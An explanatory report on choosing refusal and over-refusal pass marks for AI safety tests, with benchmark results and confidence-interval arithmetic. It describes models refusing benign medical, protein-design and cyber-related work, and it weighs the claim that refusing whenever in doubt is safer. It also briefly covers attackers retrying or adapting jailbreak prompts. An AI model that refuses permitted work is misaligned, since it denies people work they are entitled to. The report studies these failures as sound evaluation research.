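If a model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests, an attacker needs 69 tries for an even chance of getting at least one harmful response. If it refuses 99.9 percent, the attacker needs 693. A higher bar makes an attack slower and easier for the operator to notice, but doesn't make it impossible.

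Real attempts are not independent or equally likely to succeed, so the true risk can be lower or higher than the formula gives. Suppose an attacker has 14 wordings of a request. Thirteen never work and one works 70 percent of the time, so the average success rate is 5 percent. An attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it 14 times will succeed only about 7 percent of the time, because the chosen wording probably never works. An attacker who tries each wording once will succeed 70 percent of the time. The formula gives 51 percent in both cases.

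Attackers can also adjust their prompts after each refusal, as PRISM Eval's tool does. People can share a wording that works, so one success may lead to many more. But an operator can reduce the number of tries by suspending an account after several suspicious requests.

### Forecasting rare failures

A test covers far fewer requests than a service receives. The example system's test has 6,000 harmful prompts, while the service would receive 365,000 harmful requests a year, about 60 times as many. A failure too rare to appear in the test could still occur several times in a year of use.

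Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such failures from a small test. A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same query. A query that produced a refusal once might produce a harmful answer on the hundredth try. They call the chance that a query produces a given harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

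*1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)*

This replaces the single 5 percent in the repeated-attempts formula with a separate probability for each query. The most dangerous queries often account for much of the risk, and a small test may contain none of them. The method estimates how dangerous they are likely to be:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each test query, for example by sampling many responses to it.
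2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a line that relates these probabilities to how rare they are.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

The line is straight only after a transformation. If p is the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n exceeds, the method uses *log(1/n) = a × ψ + b*, where *ψ = −log(−log p)* and the test data determine a and b. Each time n grows tenfold, the logarithm of p shrinks towards zero by the same factor.

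For example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a value of 0.1 percent for the top 1 in 100 and 1 percent for the top 1 in 1,000. The base-10 logarithms of these values are −3 and −2, so the logarithm has shrunk in size by a third. Shrinking it by another third gives about −1.33, or 4.6 percent, for the top 1 in 10,000, and repeating the step gives about 13 percent for the top 1 in 100,000. A service that handles 100,000 queries should therefore expect at least one far more dangerous than any in the test.

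Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. To make this feasible, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all their settings for this task, the method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

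With 1,000 test queries, forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That is too imprecise to check a harm budget closely, but a developer could still use such a forecast as a warning that harmful answers will appear later despite a clean test result.

The method also assumes that queries in deployment resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, and a new jailbreak could make the forecast far too low. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests.

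### Why harmful answers usually cost more

The calculations don't explain why C_harm should be larger than C_refuse, or why a harmful answer should be penalized more than a wrong one. One reason is that the failures affect different people. A user who gets faulty code from a chat system usually loses time, but if the system helps that user defraud someone, the harm falls on a victim who never chose to use the system and can't switch to a better one.

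Harm may also be impossible to undo. A developer can fix a model after it has helped someone make a weapon, but that person will still have the instructions. A user who is wrongly refused can usually rephrase the question, use another service or ask a person.

Adversaries make the difference larger. People search for prompts that get past safety training, so a rare weakness in a model's safeguards can become a common route to harm. Rare arithmetic errors don't become common in this way, because nobody searches for them in order to be misled.

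Retrying helps users get useful answers, but it also helps attackers get harmful ones. Suppose the example system succeeds on 80 percent of useful tasks, its tries are independent, and the user can recognise a good answer. The user's chance of success is then 96 percent with two tries and 99.2 percent with three. An attacker's chance of getting a harmful answer rises from 5 percent with one try to about 14 percent with three. A capability bar of 80 percent can be adequate partly because users can retry, but a refusal bar has to account for retries by attackers.

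### When errors of ability are grave

This reasoning fails when users can't recognise a wrong answer or recover from it. If a chatbot wrongly says that chest pain doesn't need urgent care, the user may die, and a litigant who relies on a wrong filing deadline can lose the case.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, on written medical cases in early 2026. The service failed to send patients to an emergency department in more than half of the cases where physicians agreed this was necessary. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two.

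Yamin and colleagues re-examined 576 of those cases, of which 64 were emergencies. ChatGPT Health had identified 48 percent of the emergencies and wrongly referred about 10 percent of the other patients. The researchers then asked GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered the service, how likely each patient was to need emergency care. Its probabilities separated the emergencies from the other cases well. In separate queries, they told it that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it identified rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

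They conclude that much of the failure came from the unstated weight the service gave each kind of error, rather than from a lack of medical knowledge. They could not reproduce the service because OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions and safeguards. The service also missed more emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict at the same rate of false alarms, so this weighting does not explain all of the failure.

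The weight given to each type of error can reverse a comparison between systems. ChatGPT Health's rates imply about 33 missed emergencies and 51 unnecessary referrals. The other models in the main comparison identified 94 to 100 percent of emergencies and wrongly referred 12 to 28 percent of the other patients. A model at the worse end of both ranges would miss about 4 emergencies and make 143 unnecessary referrals. If both errors count equally, ChatGPT Health is better, with a weighted error total of 84 against 147. If a missed emergency counts five times as much as an unnecessary referral, the other model is better, with 163 against 216.

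Pass marks should therefore be high wherever errors are severe, hard to notice and hard to reverse, whether the error is a harmful answer or a wrong one. A capability bar of 80 percent might be reasonable for a general chatbot doing everyday tasks, but a triage service that missed 20 percent of emergencies would be much harder to justify.

### Whether 95 percent is stricter than 80 percent

The two percentages in the example system measure different tasks, so the higher one is not necessarily harder to meet. A modern model may easily refuse 95 percent of blunt requests for help with a crime but be unable to solve 80 percent of a set of hard programming problems.

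The choice of cases changes scores even when the task stays the same. Yamin and colleagues also ran their analysis on a larger set that counted ambiguous cases as emergencies. They measured how well each model ranked emergencies above other cases, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The main models scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on the clearer cases and between 0.88 and 0.94 on the larger set, so all of them would have met a pass mark of 0.95 on the clearer cases but none would have met it on the larger set.

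Comparing the percentages is less informative than comparing how many existing systems would fail each bar and how much harm each bar permits in use. The number of systems that would fail indicates how demanding a bar is, while working out the harm requires estimates of traffic and severity. A refusal bar could be easy to meet and still permit too much harm.

### What the model could contribute to harm

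The right refusal bar also depends on the model's abilities. A model that knows little chemistry can't do much to help someone make a chemical weapon, even if it tries, so its answers have a low S in the harm budget. If a model's answers contributed a tenth as much harm as those of the large service above, the refusal rate needed to stay within one incident a year would fall from 99.7 percent to about 97.3 percent.

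FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, proposes measuring both. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should report what a model can do without safeguards as well as how often it complies with dangerous requests once they are in place. The combination leads to four different conclusions:

| | Refuses reliably | Often complies |
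|---|---|---|
| **Little hazardous ability** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but a more capable successor would need stronger safeguards |
| **Substantial hazardous ability** | May be safe behind a controlled interface, if the developer protects the weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

They tried the approach on four models. To estimate hazardous knowledge, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from the WMDP benchmark. These questions are mild enough that models almost never refuse them. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o turn the questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. An automated judge then scored the models' responses.

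| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

FAR.AI applied limits of 60 percent accuracy and 20 percent compliance, which its summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, describes as arbitrary. Under those limits, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, o1 may be suitable for release through a controlled interface, and the other two models may be safe to release even with open weights. If the accuracy limit rises to 80 percent, all four might be suitable for release. GPT-4o's high compliance would then be a concern for its successors rather than a reason to withhold GPT-4o itself.

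All four models would have failed a 95 percent refusal bar, since even 10 percent compliance is twice what it permits. That includes Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the least hazardous knowledge of the four. Someone who thinks the bar should reflect potential harm could argue that failing Gemini is too strict. Bowen and colleagues would still want the developer to measure refusals in a weak model, because the same safeguards may have to protect a stronger one.

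The case study used only 39 requests, so one answer changes the compliance rate by about 2.6 points, and its models are now old. Multiple-choice accuracy is also only a rough measure of whether a model could help with a real weapon. A high refusal rate is less reassuring if attackers can remove the safeguards, for instance by training the model further or stealing its weights, so a model with dangerous abilities also needs protection against these attacks.

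### Why a quality score can't replace a safety test

If safety and ability rose and fell together, a developer could test one and infer the other. Developers often assume this when they quantize a model, which means storing its parameters with less numerical precision so that it needs less memory. They check that the compressed model still writes well and assume that its safety training has survived too. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption.

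Kadadekar compared 51 combinations of model and compression format, covering six small models from four families. He scored each on text quality and on safety tests, including refusals of harmful requests. He called a result a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points, or improved, while refusals fell by at least 10 points. Nine combinations met that definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it because its quality fell by slightly more than 2 points.

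The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B compressed with GPTQ. Its score on one text-quality measure rose by 8.5 points while its refusal rate fell by 68 points. A developer who looked only at quality would have concluded that compression had improved the model. Seven of the 11 models compressed with GPTQ or a similar method, AWQ, were hidden dangers. At three of the mildest compression settings, however, refusal rates changed by less than 3 points.

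No quality measure predicted safety consistently. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and in every pair, higher quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety in others. He also had a second judge model relabel 11,470 responses. Its labels matched the first judge's about 90 percent of the time, and all ten of the dangerous or nearly dangerous results held under the new labels.

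The largest models in the study had about 7 billion parameters, both judges were language models, and all the prompts were in English. Larger models may lose less of their safety training when compressed. The results still show that a good quality score doesn't guarantee safety. If the example system refused 96 percent of harmful requests before compression and lost 12 points, the smallest drop among the nine hidden dangers, its refusal rate would fall to 84 percent, and it could still pass its capability bar.

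## Why a refusal bar needs a second bar on harmless requests

A system that refuses every request scores 100 percent on a refusal benchmark. It would clear the example system's 95 percent bar and the 90 percent floor in all 12 hazard categories, despite being useless. A refusal bar therefore needs a second bar that limits refusals of harmless requests. The Chinese standards and the example system both pair a 95 percent minimum with a 5 percent maximum.

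A developer whose system falls just short of the refusal bar can reach it by making the system more cautious in general, without making it any better at recognising harmful requests.

### The trade-off curve

Harmful and harmless requests often use the same words. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to correct refusal errors, gives the example of a model refusing to explain how to blow up a balloon. It notes that more caution can increase both correct refusals and over-refusals, while less caution can produce more unsafe answers.

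Suppose a system gives each request a suspicion score and refuses every request above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes it refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The four filter settings from the earlier discussion of capping the worse error show the pattern:

| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 92% | 1% | 0.91 |
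| Medium | 95% | 3% | 0.92 |
| Strict | 99% | 12% | 0.87 |
| Very strict | 99.9% | 35% | 0.65 |

On a graph with over-refusals along the bottom and correct refusals up the side, a system's possible cut-offs form a curve from "refuse nothing" to "refuse everything". A system that refused at random would lie on the straight line between those two ends, because it would refuse the same share of harmful and harmless requests. Changing the cut-off moves a system along its curve, while better recognition of harmful requests raises the curve.

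The last column of the table is Youden's J, a measure that comes from medical testing:

*J = refusal rate on harmful requests − over-refusal rate*

J is 1 for a system that makes no mistakes and 0 for one that refuses everything, refuses nothing or refuses at random. It is negative if the system refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

Suppose two systems both pass a 95 percent refusal bar. System A refuses 96 percent of harmful requests and 3 percent of harmless ones, so its J, the first rate minus the second, is 0.93. System B refuses 99 percent of harmful requests and 40 percent of harmless ones, so its J is 0.59. A buyer who looked only at refusal rates on harmful requests would choose B.

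The example system gets 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Suppose another 100,000 are harmless but borderline, and the over-refusal rates apply only to those. System A would then answer 40 harmful requests a day and wrongly refuse 3,000 harmless ones, while System B would answer 10 and wrongly refuse 40,000. B is better only if a harmful answer is more than about 1,200 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

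J does not reflect that ratio, because it gives one percentage point of either error the same weight. It is also a poor replacement for two separate bars. Every system that meets the 95 and 5 percent limits has a J of at least 0.90, but so does a system that fails the refusal bar by refusing only 90 percent of harmful requests, if it refuses no harmless ones. J is more useful for comparing systems that have already passed both bars.

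### RefusalBench: equal on danger, far apart on harmless work

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, measured both rates on questions about computational protein design. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the *RefusalBench* of Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, which tests whether a model declines to answer when its source documents are flawed.)

The benchmark has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. Each set describes the same design task but changes the target protein:

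- **Benign:** a human protein with no biosecurity warning attached.
- **Borderline:** a protein from an organism that requires high-containment laboratories or is on the World Health Organization's list of priority pathogens.
- **Dual-use:** a toxin, or a protein from an organism that US law controls as a potential weapon or that requires the highest level of containment.

The task stays the same across tiers, so any difference in refusals between them should come from the target. The researchers sent each prompt to 19 models five times, and three judge models labelled the responses.

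A separate set of 15 prompts contained requests for help making something more harmful, with no defensive or medical purpose. Weidener and colleagues expected a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95 percent of them, and eight models did. A ninth, Claude Opus 4.8, later reached that level on Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard, after two of the three judges had changed.

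The nine models that passed this 95 percent mark refused from 3 to 91 percent of the benign prompts. The table lists J twice, once with the clearly dangerous prompts as the harmful set and once with the dual-use prompts.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J, clearly dangerous | J, dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 0.92 | 0.13 |
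| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 95% | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Sampling error can't explain a spread this wide. Each benign rate is based on 235 responses, and its 95 percent confidence interval is at most about 13 points wide. The interval for Claude Opus 4.7, for example, is 70.8 to 81.6 percent. The evidence that each model passed is weaker. A model that refused all 75 clearly dangerous requests has an interval of 95.1 to 100 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 72, so its interval is 88.9 to 98.6 percent, and its true rate could be below the pass mark. These intervals are also probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the five responses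 to each prompt were independent.

Gemini's two J values differ so much because it refused nearly all the clearly dangerous requests but few of the dual-use ones. That is a fault only if a model should refuse dual-use prompts, which have a legitimate research purpose. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could be part of a treatment. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't establish which refusals of dual-use prompts were warranted, because independent experts would have to judge that. Anyone who reports J should therefore say which prompts they counted as harmful.

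A refusal bar would also have missed a change between versions of the same model. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 all refused every clearly dangerous and every dual-use request, but from 4.6 to 4.7, refusals of benign prompts rose from 33 to 77 percent and J fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

The results describe whole services, including any filters around the model. All of Anthropic's refusals on the 15 dangerous prompts came from such content filtering. The results also cover only protein design, and high over-refusal there doesn't imply high over-refusal throughout biology. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of laboratory protocols, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each refused none of 1,490 requests, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1 percent.

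### FORTRESS: a harmless twin for each risky prompt

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to national security and public safety. Experts at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and a harmless counterpart to each on the same topic. For example, one adversarial prompt asks for a modern retelling of a 1950 robbery in Boston, including how the thieves disable today's security systems, while its counterpart asks only for an account of the robbery.

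For each adversarial prompt, the experts also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response contains harmful detail. Three judge models answer these questions, and the response's risk score is the percentage that get a "yes" from the majority. The overall risk score is the average across prompts. A separate model counts refusals of the harmless prompts. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard includes these results:

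| Model | Risk score (0–100) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o1 | 19.4 | 5.1% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.8 | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | 47.2 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

The models at the extremes fit the trade-off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score and refused harmless prompts most often, while DeepSeek R1 had the highest risk score and refused them least often. But the trade-off doesn't hold between every pair of models. Claude 4 Opus had about half of GPT-4o's risk score at nearly the same over-refusal rate, and o1 did better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both measures. A developer can therefore reduce risk without a matching rise in over-refusals.

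These are older models. For newer ones, such as Meta's Muse Spark, Scale AI lists a risk score without an over-refusal rate, so readers can't tell whether a low score reflects good judgement or general caution. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) gives both figures from the vendor's own test. With its standard system message, Palmyra x6 had a risk score of 33.0 and an over-refusal score of 3.6. Without the message, its risk score was 41.6.

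### Current models on XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest*, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, has become easy for current models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran it in August 2026 along with two harder sets. OR-Bench-Hard contains 1,319 safe prompts from the larger OR-Bench collection that are especially likely to trigger refusals. The other set was 1,187 questions from FalseReject that sound toxic but are harmless. Jordan counted a response as a written refusal only when two judge models from other companies agreed that it was one.

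| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |

The Opus 5 figures include requests that Anthropic's filter blocked. The other models' figures cover only refusals the models wrote themselves, since filters rarely blocked requests to them.

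All four models would stay within a 5 percent over-refusal ceiling on XSTest but exceed it on the other two sets, so a ceiling is of little use unless it specifies the prompt set. The source of the refusals also matters. The filter accounted for nearly three quarters of Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, so Anthropic could reduce them substantially by changing the filter, without retraining the model.

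### Why the ceiling is hard to set

People can disagree about which borderline requests are harmless, and their decisions can change whether a system passes. Suppose a system refuses 60 of the 1,000 prompts that a test's designers consider harmless. Its over-refusal rate is 6 percent, so it fails if the ceiling is 5 percent. If reviewers then decide that 50 of the refused prompts were too risky to answer, the system has wrongly refused 10 of the remaining 950, or about 1 percent, and it passes.

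Judges can also disagree about the responses. Jordan re-sent each model harmless prompts it had refused, to find the share it would sometimes answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that share ranged from 1.1 to 29.1 percent, depending on how he handled disagreements between the two judges. Those disagreements were concentrated in borderline responses, which an over-refusal test is meant to measure.

Designers also write the prompts to look dangerous. *SSP-Bench* (2026) instructs a language model to write realistic, harmless questions with "sensitive terminology that might trigger false refusals". This finds mistakes efficiently, because a system will rarely refuse a request for a pancake recipe. But the resulting refusal rate describes the hardest harmless requests and will usually be much higher than the rate in ordinary use.

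Small changes in a prompt can also change the result. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a choice between a gamble and a certain outcome. In one version of the task, Opus 5.5 refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the certain outcome did. A test that used only one order could pass or fail the same system depending on which order it used.

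The third problem is that harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones in real traffic. The example system receives 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones a day. If it refused 95 percent of the harmful requests and 5 percent of the harmless ones, it would make 950 correct refusals and about 500,000 wrong ones, so only about 1 refusal in 500 would be correct. If it wrongly refused 5 percent of the 100,000 borderline requests and no other harmless ones, wrong refusals would fall to 5,000, and about 1 refusal in 6 would be correct.

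The same 5 percent limit is therefore far too lenient for ordinary requests, though it may be strict for borderline prompts. It would be better to set two limits, such as 5 percent on borderline prompts and 0.1 percent on a random sample of ordinary requests. The second limit would still allow nearly 10,000 wrong refusals a day.

A capability bar provides some protection against over-refusal, but only if the useful tasks include topics that trigger refusals. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models can simulate environments in text, included such topics. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41 percent of the items, nearly all because of a filter for cyberattack content. It passed about 45 percent of the items it didn't refuse, or only about 26 percent of all items. A capability test on school mathematics would not have revealed the problem.

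### Scoring safe partial answers

As an earlier example showed, a system can fail a refusal-rate bar by giving safe, limited help instead of refusing. Jordan's results on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts, may include such a case. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 82.1 percent of the prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 97.4 percent. OpenAI has moved away from refusal as the goal of its safety training, so some of Sol's other responses may have been safe partial answers, which a count of refusals can't distinguish from harmful ones.

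Treating every partial answer as safe would be the opposite mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17 percent of RefusalBench's dual-use prompts, partly complied with 64 percent and fully complied with 16 percent. Counting partial answers as refusals raises its refusal rate from 17 to 81 percent. But Weidener and colleagues warn that a partial answer could be anything from a harmless redirection to a full protocol with a disclaimer. Among the nine models that often gave partial answers, judges linked only about a third of those answers to a safety concern.

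Judges therefore need to assess the content of each response. FORTRESS does this with yes-or-no questions, but an average of the scores can hide serious failures. Suppose two systems each give 100 responses, and judges ask five questions about each response. The first system gets one "yes" on each of 20 responses and none on the rest, so its average risk score is 4 out of 100. The second gets five on each of four responses and none on the rest, so its average is also 4, although it has given four complete harmful answers. A pass mark could limit the number of responses above a certain score as well as the average.

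The simplest fix is to replace the refusal bar with a limit on harmful answers, which the example system's counting rules already amount to. On harmless prompts, the judge needs to check whether the user got the information they needed. A vague overview can then pass on a harmful request but fail on a harmless one. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a platform that combines more than 40 safety and security tests, uses a similar split. "I do not know" passes its tests for invented facts but fails its tests for over-refusal.

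Searching responses for typical refusal phrases is an unreliable substitute for judges. Across all of Jordan's prompts, it put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8 percent, compared with 20.9 percent from the judges. The phrase search overcounted because the model often began with a refusal and then answered. It underestimated Opus 5's refusal rate, at 7.0 percent compared with the judges' 11.5 percent.

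### Minor cost or safety failure

Some people consider over-refusal a minor problem, mainly because a wrong refusal is easier to undo than a harmful answer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes refusing whenever in doubt as safer, but says it could affect clinicians and frustrate students and teachers. If a harmful answer could help someone cause a pandemic, preventing one might justify many wrong refusals.

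That argument holds only if the extra refusals prevent harmful answers, and they may not. *Evaluating calibrated refusal* (2026), a study of AI agents in biotechnology, found that refusals of benign work were at least as common as refusals of concealed hazards. Most came from filters that acted before the model had reasoned about the task. J is then zero or negative, and the refusals block benign work without singling out the dangerous requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, treats refusing benign science and giving out high-risk information as two failures of the same safeguards.

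Others consider over-refusal a safety failure because people also use AI systems to prevent harm. A nurse may need to know which drug combinations are lethal, and a laboratory may need to know how a pathogen escapes containment. Knight and colleagues add that broad refusals can create a false sense of security, because they hide weaknesses that would show up if the request were worded differently.

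The clearest evidence that refusals can block ordinary knowledge comes from health. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compared Claude Fable 5 with three other models. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Fable 5 missed 258 questions, and all three other models answered 215 of those correctly. On every benchmark where it refused a meaningful share of questions, Fable 5 ranked last of the four overall but first on the questions it answered. The MedQA result suggests that most of the questions it refused were no harder than the rest, though any that were harder may have inflated its ranking on the questions it answered.

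The study used exam questions, not patients, so it doesn't show that refusals injured anyone. The harm from a refusal depends on whether the user has another source of help and enough time to reach it. A student can look up the answer later, but someone who asks whether a child has swallowed a dangerous dose may not have time. A refusal that doesn't direct them to emergency help could be as harmful as a wrong answer.

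Refusing harmless requests also does more harm when a system works through a task in many steps. Weidener and colleagues point out that one refusal can stop an automated research process completely. If each of 10 harmless steps has an independent 5 percent chance of refusal, the process will finish only about 60 percent of the time. To finish 95 percent of the time, it would need an over-refusal rate of about 0.5 percent per step, a tenth of the example system's ceiling.

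## How many test prompts it takes to show 95 percent

Suppose the example system refuses 475 of the 500 harmful prompts in one hazard category, an observed refusal rate of 95 percent. Its true rate, the share it would refuse across all harmful requests of that kind, could be higher or lower, and another 500 prompts might produce 18 or 33 failures instead of 25. A 95 percent bar can therefore mean that the observed rate must reach 95 percent, or that the test must give good evidence that the true rate does, which is much harder to achieve.

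*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions, most of which nobody has written. The test score is then an estimate of the average over that population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that some testers only want to know about performance on the particular questions in the test. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, calls this "benchmark accuracy", and calls performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because it includes chance variation in which questions the test contains.

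If a regulator published a fixed list of prompts and required a model to refuse 95 percent of them, the choice of prompts would add no uncertainty. For a bar on "harmful requests" in general, the margin of error has to be wider because the test prompts are only a sample of those requests.

### The binomial model

If testers draw prompts at random and independently, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution. For a true refusal rate r, the chance of exactly x failures in n prompts is:

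*P(x) = n! ÷ (x! × (n − x)!) × (1 − r)^x × r^(n − x)*

The first factor counts the possible sequences of refusals and failures with x failures, and the last two give the chance of any one such sequence. With 500 prompts and a true rate of 95 percent, the average number of failures is 25 and the standard deviation is √(500 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 4.9, so anything from 15 to 35 failures would not be unusual.

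### A test with no failures

The arithmetic is simplest when the system refuses every prompt. If the true refusal rate is 95 percent, the chance of n refusals in a row is 0.95^n, which is 5.1 percent for 58 prompts and 4.9 percent for 59. After 59 refusals and no failures, a tester can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at least 95 percent.

The 95 percent bar is separate from the 95 percent confidence level, which means that a system below the bar would pass at most 5 percent of the time. A pass doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the system is above the bar.

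For any bar r, the required number of prompts is *ln(0.05) ÷ ln(r)*, rounded up. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer because ln(0.05) is about −3. If n prompts produce no failures, the true violation rate is probably no higher than 3 ÷ n.

| Bar | Prompts needed with no failures | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 30 |
| 95% | 59 | 60 |
| 99% | 299 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 3,000 |

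Very small tests can't support a 95 percent claim. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026), which describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese, used 16 harmful prompts to check safety during development. A model with a true refusal rate of 95 percent would refuse all 16 about 44 percent of the time, and a perfect score would only rule out true rates below about 83 percent. For this reason, the paper expanded the final test to 218 prompts.

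A zero-failure test needs the fewest prompts but fails many good systems. A system that refuses 99 percent of harmful requests would get through 59 prompts without a failure only 55 percent of the time. With more prompts, testers can allow some failures and still show 95 percent at the same confidence. They can allow one failure in 93 prompts or two in 124.

### Confidence bounds when some prompts fail

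Miller's basic formula for the standard error of a pass-or-fail score is *√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*, where p is the observed rate and n is the number of prompts. For 475 refusals in 500 prompts, the formula gives 0.97 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 93.1 to 96.9 percent.

This formula works well for large tests with middling scores, but safety scores are usually close to 100 percent. If a system refuses all 20 prompts in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though 20 refusals don't prove that the system would refuse every harmful prompt. Two older methods avoid this problem.

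The **Wilson interval**, from 1927, considers each possible true rate and keeps those that are reasonably consistent with the observed rate. Its lower bound is:

*[p + z² ÷ 2n − z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)*

A release test needs only a lower bound, so z is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence. For 475 refusals in 500, the bound is 93.1 percent, well short of the bar. (The two-sided interval uses 1.96 and runs from 92.7 to 96.6 percent.)

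The **Clopper–Pearson interval**, from 1934, uses the binomial formula directly. Its lower bound is the true rate at which a system would have a 5 percent chance of scoring at least as well as it did. The interval guarantees the stated confidence but is slightly too cautious. The Wilson bound is an approximation and can be slightly too generous. With no failures, 52 prompts are enough to show 95 percent using the Wilson bound, compared with 59 using Clopper–Pearson, but a system exactly at the bar would pass the 52-prompt test about 7 percent of the time.

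Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared such methods in simulations of small AI tests. He recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results with 15 to 100 items and strongly advises against bootstrapping with fewer than 100. Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test results. If the results contain no failures, no resample will either, so the interval has zero width.

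In Manacá's final result, the model refused 212 of the 218 prompts, or 97.2 percent. Menezes and colleagues report a two-sided Wilson interval of 94.1 to 98.7 percent. Even the less demanding one-sided lower bound is about 94.8 percent, so the test does not quite show a true rate of at least 95 percent.

### False acceptance and false rejection

In the example system, a single category has to meet only the 90 percent floor, but suppose the testers hold one category of 500 prompts to the 95 percent bar. If the observed rate has to meet the bar, the system can fail up to 25 prompts. If the lower confidence bound has to meet it, the system can fail up to 16, because 16 failures give a bound of 95.2 percent and 17 give one just under 95 percent. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson methods both give this limit. The basic standard-error formula would raise it to 18, and a system whose true rate is exactly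 95 percent would then pass about 9 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent or less.

The binomial formula gives the chance that a system passes under each rule:

| True refusal rate | Passes if at most 25 fail | Passes if at most 16 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 94% | 20% | 0.3% |
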